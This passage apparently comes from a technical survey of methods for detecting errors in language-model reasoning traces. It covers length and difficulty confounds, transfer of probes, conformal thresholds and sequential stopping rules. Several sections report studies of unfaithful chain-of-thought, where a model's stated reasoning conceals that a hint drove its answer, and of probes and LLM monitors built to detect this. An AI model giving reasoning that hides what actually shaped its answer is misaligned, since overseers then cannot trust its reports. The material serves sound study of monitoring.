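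HaluEval's right and wrong answers also differ in authorship, since people wrote the right ones and a model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that used only which words appeared in each answer separated the two with an AUROC of 96.6%. Some of GeoReason's success on HaluEval may therefore reflect who wrote the text.

The paper excluded both datasets from the evaluation of its own detector and kept twelve on which the shortest-answer rule scored below chance. Length could still partly explain the detector's results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the rule was right only 9.8% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. If right answers there tend to be longer, a detector could benefit from favoring longer answers.

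### Sanity checks on the final answer

A detector meant to assess a reasoning trace may instead be relying on the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* tests for this with two changes that leave the reasoning intact. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one, in a standard format, and REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. Each output keeps its original label as right or wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should still work after either change.

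The researchers sampled ten traces per question from five models on four benchmarks, covering object tracking, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and causal claims. They compared TRACT, their own text-only detector, with seven others. These are average AUROCs over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, along with the average size of the gap between FORCE and REMOVE:

| Detector | What it uses | FORCE | REMOVE | Average gap, in points |
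|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | Identical final answers | 50.0% | 51.1% | 3.8 |
| Semantic negentropy | Responses grouped by meaning | 50.0% | 53.6% | 7.6 |
| Non-contradiction probability | Contradictions between responses | 54.6% | 54.8% | 3.2 |
| BERTScore consistency | Similarity of individual tokens | 57.2% | 56.3% | 3.6 |
| Cosine similarity | Similarity of embeddings | 56.7% | 56.9% | 3.5 |
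| Semantic embedding uncertainty | Spread of embeddings | 52.6% | 57.4% | 10.2 |
| RACE | Consistency of reasoning and answers | 53.1% | 59.7% | 11.8 |
| TRACT | Wording and step lengths | 67.2% | 68.0% | 1.3 |

RACE was the least stable detector. On the science questions with Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 24% under FORCE and 59% under REMOVE. On the mathematics benchmark, semantic negentropy, a rescaled form of semantic entropy, was at chance for every model under FORCE but reached 80% for one model under REMOVE. Exact-match repetition is bound to fail under FORCE, because every trace then has the same answer. The three detectors based on contradictions, token similarity and cosine similarity were fairly stable except on the causal claims, but their average AUROCs were low.

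TRACT combines eleven features of the text, such as trends in hedging and how often a trace contains questions. It had the highest average AUROC under both changes, although its AUROC was only 45% for Amazon's Nova Pro on object tracking. Its stability is weak evidence that it assesses reasoning, because it deletes answer announcements before computing its features, so REMOVE could have little effect on its scores.

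Length and difficulty could also explain much of TRACT's success. Its features include average words per step, the length of the longest step and the largest number of steps in any of the ten traces. It gives one score per question, so the evaluation includes no comparisons within a question. The paper also reports no baseline that uses only length or only the question. The researchers acknowledge that passing both checks does not prove that a detector verifies the logic.

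Someone who only wants to find wrong answers has no reason to ignore the final answer. On unmodified traces, combining TRACT with the best other detector raised its average AUROC by 5 to 20 points, depending on the model. Exact-match repetition, which uses the final answer, was among the detectors that helped most consistently.

### A question-only control in practice

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used a question-only control in a study of unfaithful traces, in which the stated reasoning did not produce the answer. They collected traces for problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved unaided. When the model got a problem wrong, they asked again with a hint pointing to the right answer and kept the new trace if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint.

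One group of traces came from problems the model had solved at first, and the other came from problems it had failed at first. A probe trained on hidden states from the traces separated the groups with an AUROC of 75.2%, but a probe given only the questions reached 64.6%. Part of the trace probe's performance may therefore reflect how difficult the problems were.

The researchers then applied both probes to wrong answers whose traces people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Averaged over layers, the trace probe scored 61.6% and the question-only probe 41.3%. A classifier that used only the text of the traces scored 47.6%. These results make it unlikely that the trace probe transferred merely by recognising difficult questions.

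The control does not rule out other explanations. The trace probe may have detected a stylistic feature that the text classifier missed, and each set of traces may have its own link between questions and labels. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the question-only probe fell from 66.4% to 50.3%, but the trace probe did not transfer either (48.4%), so there was no transfer to explain. Both tests were also about faithfulness rather than correctness.

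### Four controls

The best way to control for topic and difficulty is to compare one model's right and wrong answers to the same question. Sourav and Balwani's main comparison matched the question but not the model. Zhou and colleagues matched both when they tested four certainty scores on five models. Every score was better at identifying questions a model would answer well than at separating right from wrong answers to one question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance at the second task. However, comparing answers this way excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

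A study with only one answer per question can compare questions of similar difficulty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into five difficulty levels for each of three models and found that its probe beat a language-model judge in all 15 groups. The probe's advantage was therefore not limited to easy problems, but this method controls for difficulty less tightly than comparing several answers to the same question.

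A second control is to compare outputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four groups by length, and its detector had an AUROC of at least 95% in each. But such groups can still be too broad. The one with the longest outputs ranged from 174 to 854 characters. Angdembay and colleagues found that the number of unsupported steps in a trace helped identify unfaithful reasoning behind right answers, but the share of unsupported steps did not, so the count mostly reflected length.

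Matching traces by length can also remove real evidence of a mistake, because the mistake may have caused the model to write a longer trace. To test whether length itself changes uncertainty scores, Braun and colleagues lengthened traces without adding information that should have changed the model's certainty. Some scores rose and others fell, depending on how each score combined the values of individual tokens.

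The third control is a question-only baseline, which should use the best available predictor. Bulut notes that a probe on the model's hidden states before it generates an answer would be a stronger predictor than the simple text statistics used in that study.

Fourth, a text-only baseline tests whether hidden states add information beyond the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 75.8%, but a fine-tuned language model did better.

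### When a confounded signal is still useful

A user who wants fewer wrong answers may not care why a score works. In the invented example, rejecting every 5,000-token trace raises accuracy among the remaining answers from 55% to 90%. The effect was smaller on real traces in *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), where discarding those longer than 12,000 words raised accuracy among the rest from 73.2% to 80.6% on AIME 2024. That limit removed 30% of the traces, and a stricter limit of 8,000 words lowered accuracy to 71.9%.

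Information about difficulty can also show where more computation is worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to generate, and certainty near the end to weight each answer's vote. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy with less than a fifth of the tokens generated for a majority vote among 256 responses, which reached 78.7%.

These uses depend on the confound persisting. In Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of length fell by 8 to 22 points for all eight models on benchmarks other than MATH-500. Changing the model can matter too. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that long traces were a sign of failure for DeepSeek-R1, but that Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% of problems right even in the longest tenth of its traces, only a few points below its best. A length limit chosen for DeepSeek-R1 would mostly discard right answers from Qwen3-30B-Thinking.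 Even when the confound persists, a difficulty signal helps little in choosing between answers to the same question. In the invented example, the length rule rejects every right answer to the hard questions.

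## Transfer to tasks the detector has not seen

The length limit that suits DeepSeek-R1 but not Qwen3-30B-Thinking is a simple case of poor transfer. Researchers build a detector on one kind of output, and users then apply it to another. The new outputs may differ in task (for example, law instead of arithmetic), model, or format (for example, free text instead of numbered steps), and they often differ in several of these at once.

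On a new task, a detector can rank outputs poorly or have the wrong threshold, and either problem can occur without the other. The ranking may depend on a reference set or trained weights that do not suit the new task.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Suppose a detector flags every answer with a suspicion score above 0.5. On one new task all its scores are 0.5 higher than before, and on another they are half as large:

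| Task | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 94% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| New, scores higher | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 94% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New, scores halved | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 | 94% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 94%, but the threshold is useless on both new tasks. Thresholds of 1.0 and 0.25 would restore the original performance, but finding them normally requires some labelled answers from each task. If the AUROC falls to 50%, no threshold can help.

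Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found this problem in 2026 when they tested several ways of analysing reasoning traces. They chose each threshold on familiar data, kept it fixed, and scored each method by multiplying the share of positive cases it flagged by the share of negative cases it did not flag. Guessing gives 0.25 on this measure. In the table above, the product falls from 0.56 to zero on both new tasks. One of their real tests was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would report more or less confidence in its answer after a trace. On new material, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.60, but the product was close to zero.

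### Different directions for different tasks

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, so it measures how far the hidden state lies along one direction. If the hidden states for right and wrong answers differed along the same direction in every task, a probe trained on one task would work on the others.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested transfer by training a separate probe on each of seven datasets and applying it to the other six. Probes trained on any of the three sets of general-knowledge questions worked fairly well on the other two. Probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly did not work on other subjects. The main tests used Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other small models gave similar results.

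They attribute the failures to the angles between the probes' weight vectors. The cosine similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs, compared with more than 0.7 for two of the general-knowledge sets. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for these vectors, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, not 90°. Pairs with more similar weights transferred better, but similarity accounted for only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

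Angles between probes' weight vectors can also be misleading. For example, the weight vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles. But if the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.97, so the probes would rank most outputs in nearly the same order. The measured drops in AUROC are therefore better evidence of poor transfer than the angles.

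Training a probe on more tasks did not fix its poor transfer to new ones. A probe trained on six datasets still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh alone. Azizian and colleagues also used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted combination of the six other probes, but this did worse than the seventh dataset's own probe too. However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven probes trained on one dataset each, so one probe can apparently cover many tasks if it is trained on examples of each.

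Not many of those examples are needed. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each task by averaging the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over 50 multiple-choice questions. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15, while in a third model they partly overlapped. The science direction worked on related subjects but not on the misconceptions. Using 100 questions did not improve the results, and computing a direction took less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card. Where someone can label 50 answers for each new task, refitting may be easier than building a detector that transfers.

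### Recognising a step and recognising an error

Some information in hidden states transfers to new tasks much better than correctness does. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, recorded the hidden state just before each step label, and trained probes to recognise which step was coming next. Without retraining, these probes recognised each of the first five steps with at least 85% accuracy on competition mathematics and 89% on MMLU. Most of them also worked on two differently trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

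The team then trained a classifier to predict whether the final answer would be right. It used the hidden state just before the answer and the change since the last step. These are its AUROCs:

| Test questions | Format | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Numbered steps | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Numbered steps | 73% |
| MMLU | Numbered steps | 64% |
| GSM8K | Model's own choice | 60% |

The largest drop came from changing the format while keeping the same set of questions. For comparison, using only the number of steps as a predictor gave an AUROC of 65% in the original GSM8K test. The classifier reads the hidden state just before a fixed marker that introduces the answer. A model may omit that marker if the prompt doesn't ask for it, which could explain part of the drop. Sun and colleagues conclude that the overall structure of reasoning is similar across tasks, but the signs of an error depend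 on the kinds of mistake each task produces.

### Reading the changes between layers

A probe may transfer badly because it has learned the topic or wording of its training data, one of the shortcuts that also inflate results within a single dataset. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, try to remove such information by subtraction. For each token and each layer, they compute

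displacement = hidden state after the next layer − hidden state after this layer

Suppose the first coordinate is 10 at every layer for one topic, and the hidden state moves from (10, 1) to (10, 3). The displacement is (0, 2). For another topic, the first coordinate is −4 and the hidden state moves from (−4, 1) to (−4, 3). The displacement is again (0, 2), because subtraction cancels anything that stays constant between layers.

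The displacements for all tokens and layers go into an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The researchers feed the language model each question with each candidate answer in turn, and the LSTM learns to give the right candidate the highest score.

After training on ARC-Challenge, this detector had an average accuracy of 79.3% on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe. More than half of that lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the detector scored 96.9% and the probe 55.5%. The 96.9% looks suspicious because a version of the detector trained on BoolQ scored only 85.1% there. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 8.8 percentage points to 4.2.

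It isn't clear that subtraction caused the rest. An LSTM that read the full hidden states did even better after training on ARC-Challenge, averaging 83.6% on the unseen benchmarks. Displacements did better after training on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, with 76.8% against 69.9% for the full hidden states.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* later tested the same method and reported much weaker transfer. After training on ARC-Challenge, the displacement detector averaged 63.2% on unseen benchmarks, slightly below a linear probe's 64.1%. The two papers used the same language model but somewhat different benchmarks. On the six unseen benchmarks they share, the displacement detector averaged 77% in the original paper and 66% in the later one, so the choice of benchmarks does not explain the gap.

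### Adding back part of the hidden state

Subtraction can also remove information that the detector needs, because the same change may be a good sign in one context and a bad sign in another. The later paper therefore keeps the displacement reader and adds two others that see a limited part of the hidden states:

- The region reader looks at the last token of the answer in six layers and assigns it to one of 128 learned categories. It discards everything about the hidden states except the category.
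- The direction reader looks at the answer's tokens in the same six layers but discards the length of each hidden state. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8).

A small network combines the three readers into one score. The researchers trained the detector on each of six benchmarks in turn and tested it on the other five, plus MMLU and a set of short stories with two possible endings. This table gives the average accuracy on the seven unseen benchmarks, where guessing would score just under 30%:

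| Trained on | Linear probe | Displacement alone | All three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa (motives and reactions) | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

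The three-part detector was the best of these methods for every training set. It also had the best average result with two larger Qwen models, although each model needed its own newly trained detector. Making the displacement reader several times larger did not close the gap, so the three-part detector's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

The detector's score still depended on its training set. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 74.2% after training on that benchmark, 72.4% after training on ARC-Easy and 61.1% after training on HellaSwag.

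This is the strongest evidence here that a detector of errors can transfer, but the detector is supervised, and its task is to choose among supplied answers rather than decide whether to trust one answer. Suppose it scores the right answer to one question 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. On another question, it scores the right answer 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. It chooses correctly both times, but no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones across the two questions, and the AUROC over all eight scores is only 75%.

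Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but the supplied answers are usually short and show no intermediate steps. Damirchi and colleagues leave the study of errors in a model's own multi-step reasoning to future work.

### Transfer in one direction

A detector can transfer from one task to another but not back again. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked whether they were correct. They trained probes to predict the model's reply from the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. One probe learned from TriviaQA, and the other from MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The MNLI results cover only the "neither" category. These are the AUROCs:

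| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 98.6% | 58.7% |
| MNLI | 93.4% | 86.8% |

The angle between the two probes' weights cannot explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The cosine was only 0.13, yet one transfer worked very well. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe learned a general sign of a bad answer, while the TriviaQA probe learned a more specific one. For example, two features might be useful on TriviaQA, but only one of them on MNLI. A probe trained on MNLI would learn the shared feature and work on both tasks, whereas a probe trained on TriviaQA might rely mostly on the other feature.

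These probes predict whether the model will accept its own answer, which is an unreliable sign that the answer is correct. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA, so a probe that predicted acceptance perfectly would still miss most of the errors. Other probes, trained to predict whether the model would successfully revise a wrong answer, worked within each task, but their AUROCs fell to between 48% and 55% on the other task.

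### Simple probes and model monitors

A second language model can also read the trace and judge it, with little or no training data. Ivanova and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 used this way with probes and with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. Their nine tasks included predicting whether a model would soon stop reasoning and detecting whether a hint had influenced its answer, but none involved judging whether the reasoning was correct.

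The probes and the word-frequency classifier did better than GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. On average across the seven main tasks, the probes and the classifier each beat every version of the GPT-5.2 monitor on unfamiliar data. The researchers call this a slight lead and warn that seven tasks are too few for firm conclusions. The simple methods also had more labelled examples, often hundreds or thousands, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most.

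Probes and GPT-5.2 differed most clearly in predicting the end of a trace. Probes trained on other subjects had AUROCs above 90% on mathematics puzzles. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-5.2 predicted at least 97% of the time that the model was about to stop, although the model was about to stop in only half of all cases. On the hint task, the word-frequency classifier's score fell from 0.65 to 0.40 on new material, and the score of GPT-5.2 without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46, both measured by the product of the two shares.

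One task comes close to testing whether a trace is unusual for the model that wrote it. The researchers sampled at least 200 answers to each question, most of them moral dilemmas, and tested whether each method could tell from a single trace if it had reached the common answer or the rare one. Most methods were close to chance on new material. The word-frequency classifier kept 98% of its original score, but that score was 0.246, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the small drop does not show that it transfers well.

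### Changing the model

Detectors that read hidden states usually need retraining for each new model. Text-based detectors avoid that problem, but models also differ in style.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of unfaithful reasoning on nearly 15,000 traces from eight models. Every existing detector lost at least 15 percentage points of AUROC under at least one change of subject, model or language. AUROCs were between 58% and 66% when the new model came from the same family as the one used for training, between 54% and 62% for open models from other families, and between 52% and 60% for closed ones. Training on three or four models instead of one raised the average to 65%.

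The team also checked whether detectors gave the same verdict after harmless changes, such as a paraphrase. More than 80% of the disagreements came from random variation between runs, which occurred even when the data stayed the same. Their detector, SIFT, was more consistent than any other single detector, but averaging four runs of an ordinary detector nearly matched it. SIFT also declined to give a verdict on 51% of traces. These results concern faithfulness, but random variation could affect error detectors too, so a transfer result based on a single training run deserves some caution.

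### Detectors that do not learn from errors

Training-free detectors such as NCI and fDBD have no weights to refit. Both stayed above chance on every benchmark in their main tests. However, the AUROC for each benchmark measures only ranking, so it cannot show whether one threshold would have worked for all of them.

The natural range of a score can vary widely between tasks. Ivanova and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-32B during its reasoning and measured the entropy over the possible answers. The average entropy was about 0.03 on reading comprehension, 0.28 on medical questions and 0.45 on a mixed set of reasoning problems. A threshold of 0.2 would be almost seven times the average for reading comprehension but below the average for the other two.

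The ranking may not carry over either. Before using the LSTM, Damirchi and colleagues tried simple measures of movement between layers, including speed, acceleration and curvature. Speed did best with Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure was reliable across the benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-14B, all were much less accurate than choosing the candidate the model considered most likely.

How well that simple choice works depends on the type of error. It averaged only 55.1% on the eight reasoning benchmarks in the tests of the three-part detector, compared with 73.1% for the trained detector. But it beat the trained detector by 5 to 14 percentage points on all three sets of passages in which the wrong options changed a single fact. Likelihood works well on those passages because a false detail in otherwise fluent text tends to be improbable, whereas a mistaken conclusion in a reasoning problem may still be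 probable.

Reference-based detectors have a more basic difficulty, because any new task may be far from the reference set. Raising the threshold does not necessarily fix this. Suppose the reference examples have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in each direction, the first coordinate reflects the topic, and errors add 3 to the second:

| Task | Right answer | Squared distance | Wrong answer | Squared distance |
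|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 3) | 9 |
| New | (11, 0) | 121 | (10, 3) | 109 |

The right answer has a first coordinate one unit higher than the wrong answer in both rows. Near the centre this difference hardly matters, but far from it the same difference outweighs the error and reverses the ranking. Real hidden states may well behave like this. When Azizian and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was much smaller than the difference between tasks.

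The obvious remedy is to build a new reference set of correct answers to similar questions, but this requires knowing what the new task is and being able to verify some answers. A single reference set for many tasks would contain several clusters, which a detector based on one mean and covariance models poorly.

### Long traces and larger systems

Most of these results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the positive ones involve short multiple-choice answers. Extending them to a system that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens would be difficult even with full access to the model. For a 30,000-token trace from a model with 32 layers, the displacement reader would have to process 960,000 vectors. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, storing them in half precision would take about 8 gigabytes. The region and direction readers use at most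 the last 64 tokens of an answer, so they would miss nearly all of the trace. Ivanova and colleagues tested traces of hundreds or thousands of words but did not measure correctness.

A long run may also involve several kinds of work. If a system reads documents, writes code and then interprets the results, its trace could differ from the detector's reference or training data in more than one place. None of the experiments in this section tested that. Refitting the detector would also be harder, because 50 answers are easy to label when a benchmark supplies the correct option, but an expert might need hours to check a single long run.

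## From a score to a decision

A suspicion score is only useful once someone decides which scores to act on. How well that works depends on the detector and the model's error rate.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers while flagging 20% of the right ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 180 false ones, so only 31% of its flags are right. If the scores follow bell curves, this detector has an AUROC of 88%, which few of the methods described so far have reached on reasoning errors. Here is the same detector at three error rates:

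| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 0.25% |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows. A benchmark that the model often fails therefore makes flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. For half the flags in the last row to be right, the detector would have to catch the same eight errors while flagging only eight of the 990 correct answers, or 0.8%.

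### Setting a threshold from examples

Developers usually choose a threshold with a calibration set, a collection of outputs that they did not use to build the detector. To limit false alarms to about 5%, they can score many right answers and put the threshold where 5% of them exceed it. A conformal p-value makes this more precise:

p = (1 + number of calibration answers scoring at least as high) ÷ (number of calibration answers + 1)

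Suppose the calibration set has 99 right answers, and three of them score at least as high as a new answer. Then p is 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04, and a detector with a 5% limit flags the new answer. If that answer is right and comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so p is 0.05 or less only 5% of the time. This 5% rate holds for any score, even one that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a flagged answer is right also depends on the model's error rate, so a p of 0.04 does not mean that chance is 4%.

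Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 99 examples, about one set in ten gives an actual rate above 8%. With 999, the rate usually falls between 3.6% and 6.4%. They also construct more cautious p-values whose guarantee holds, with a chosen probability, for the set a developer actually has, though these can catch fewer outliers.

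For a batch of outputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of flags that are wrong, which a limit on the false alarm rate does not do. To keep that share to at most 20% among 1,000 answers, it finds the largest number k for which at least k answers have a p-value of k × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 or less, and flags those answers. Flagging 50 answers, for example, requires 50 p-values of 0.01 or less. Bates and colleagues proved that this limit holds for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on one calibration set. If errors are rare and the score is weak, the procedure may flag nothing.

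All these guarantees require new correct answers to come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. They fail, as any fixed threshold does, on a task where correct answers score higher than they did in calibration. On such a task, a low p-value may show only that an answer is unlike the calibration set. Even on familiar data, none of these methods guarantees that the detector will catch any particular share of the errors.

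### Combining several scores

A developer with several scores may not know which will work on a given task. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine four, using a procedure adapted from *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022):

1. Have the model answer the question 20 times.
2. Compute four measures of disagreement among the answers: semantic entropy, a variant that groups the answers differently, lexical similarity, and the "spectral eigenvalue", which roughly counts the groups in a network of similar answers.
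3. Turn each score into a conformal p-value, using a calibration set of questions that the model answers reliably.
4. Sort the four p-values from lowest to highest.
5. Flag the question if, for any j from 1 to 4, the j-th p-value is at most α ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) × j/4, where α is the permitted false alarm rate.

With α at 10%, the four limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The full formula lowers them slightly to allow for chance variation in the calibration set. If the p-values are 0.02, 0.03, 0.035 and 0.2, the third is below its limit, so the method flags the question even though none of the p-values is below the first limit. Flagging every question with at least one p-value below 0.1 would give a false alarm rate of 34% if the scores were independent. Dividing by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 keeps the guarantee valid however the scores are related, which matters here because all four come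 from the same 20 answers.

The main tests used Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. An appendix covers arithmetic word problems, including GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the share of unreliable questions that each method caught at a 10% false alarm rate, from the worst model to the best:

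| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% | 60–61% |
| Variant of semantic entropy | 56–71% | 78–90% | 37–43% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61–68% | 85–89% | 92–97% |
| Lexical similarity | 40–73% | 30–57% | 0% |
| Combined method | 57–71% | 82–91% | 87–91% |

The combined method was best with three of the four models on TriviaQA and with none on CoQA or GSM8K. Its advantage is that it never failed badly, whereas lexical similarity was the best score for two models on CoQA but useless on GSM8K.

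The way the questions were labeled makes the task easier than detecting wrong answers. A question counted as reliable if at least 18 of its 20 answers overlapped sufficiently with the reference answer. Reliable questions therefore have consistent answers almost by definition, and all four scores measure consistency. The scores would probably not flag a question that the model gets wrong in the same way all 20 times.

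The experiments also do not test the guarantee. The standard calibration set of 1,000 questions was too small for the theorem, and Li and colleagues adjusted the limits by experiment until the false alarm rate was 10%. Calibrating on a mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA worked about as well as using one dataset, but the mixture contained questions from the dataset under test.

### Testing at every step

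A detector that checks a trace as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1% false alarm rate at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows this effect in simulated tosses of a fair coin. Testing for bias at the 5% level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses gave a false alarm in 16.5% of runs.

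The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With an overall limit of 1% and 50 steps, each step has a limit of 0.02%. This works even if the steps are related, but a conformal p-value can only be that low if the calibration set has at least 4,999 examples. The developer must also know the maximum number of steps in advance.

If the length of the trace is unknown, the limits can shrink as it goes on. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) gives the j-th segment of a text a share of 6 ÷ (π²j²), and these shares never add up to more than 1. If the same shares were applied to reasoning steps with an overall limit of 1%, the first step would get 0.6% but the fiftieth only 0.0002%, so flagging a late error would take much stronger evidence than flagging an early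 one.

Another option is to calibrate on whole traces. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the highest suspicion score in each successful trace and sets the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it. One threshold then covers every step, however the steps are related. This version needs at least 116 successful traces for an overall false-alarm limit of 5%.

They apply this threshold to a score that accumulates evidence:

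evidence after step t = probability of the scores so far in a failed trace ÷ their probability in a successful one

If each new score is twice as likely in a failed trace as in a sound one, the likelihood ratio doubles at every step and reaches 128 after seven steps. When the probabilities are exact, this ratio is an e-process, which means that it starts at 1 and is not expected to grow while the trace is sound. The chance that an e-process ever reaches 100 on a sound trace is at most 1%, however long the trace is. In the coin simulation, an e-process kept false alarms to 3.1%. Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the probabilities, so they rely on the calibrated threshold instead.

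On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the limit on the false alarm rate was 40%. The method that accumulates evidence caught 78% of failures with a false alarm rate of 31%, while calibrating the maximum of the original score caught only 36%, with a false alarm rate of 12%. Accumulating evidence therefore helped, but such a high limit would be hard to accept in practice.

The method can also save computation by stopping traces that seem likely to fail. On MATH it used 84% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. That is barely better than skipping 16% of the questions at random, which would leave accuracy at about 48%. On its best dataset, the method kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

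In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) decide when a model should stop reasoning without using calibration data. They regularly ask the model for a provisional answer and track how long it stays the same. The model stops and gives its answer if one e-process finds enough evidence that this stability is above its recent trend, and gives up on the question if another finds enough evidence that stability is falling.

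Averaged over three models and four mathematics datasets, this method reached 57.4% accuracy with half the usual tokens, compared with 44.1% for the best calibrated rule and 72.6% for full traces. When the rules could stop early only to give an answer, the gap narrowed to 56.7% for this method and 54.5% for the best calibrated rule. The guarantee limits only how often the method mistakes a signal with no real trend for one with a trend, so it could still hold when a model settles early on a wrong answer.

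### What to do with a flagged answer

| Response | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | Right answers lost to false alarms | No answer is better than a doubtful one |
| Sample again | More output from the same model | The model does not keep making the same error |
| Ask a stronger model | A more expensive call | The stronger model succeeds where the first one fails |
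| Ask a person | Time, often an expert's | The person can find the error |

In the first example, with 100 errors and 260 flags, withholding every flagged answer raises the accuracy of the answers shown from 90% to 97.3%, but it also withholds 180 correct answers. A person who checks the flagged answers reads just over three for each error found. If only ten of the 1,000 answers were wrong, that person would read about 26 for each error found.

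Replacing the flagged answers can lower accuracy. Suppose the same model tries again and corrects 20% of the flagged errors but gets 10% of the flagged right answers wrong. This adds 16 correct answers and loses 18. A stronger model that corrects 70% of the errors and gets 5% of the right answers wrong adds 56 and loses nine, which raises overall accuracy to 94.7%.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measured these gains and losses in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They used a simplified semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, to decide which of 250 GSM8K questions to pass from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 12-billion-parameter version:

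| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small model only | 37.2% |
| Pass on 56% at random | 43.5% |
| Large model only | 48.4% |
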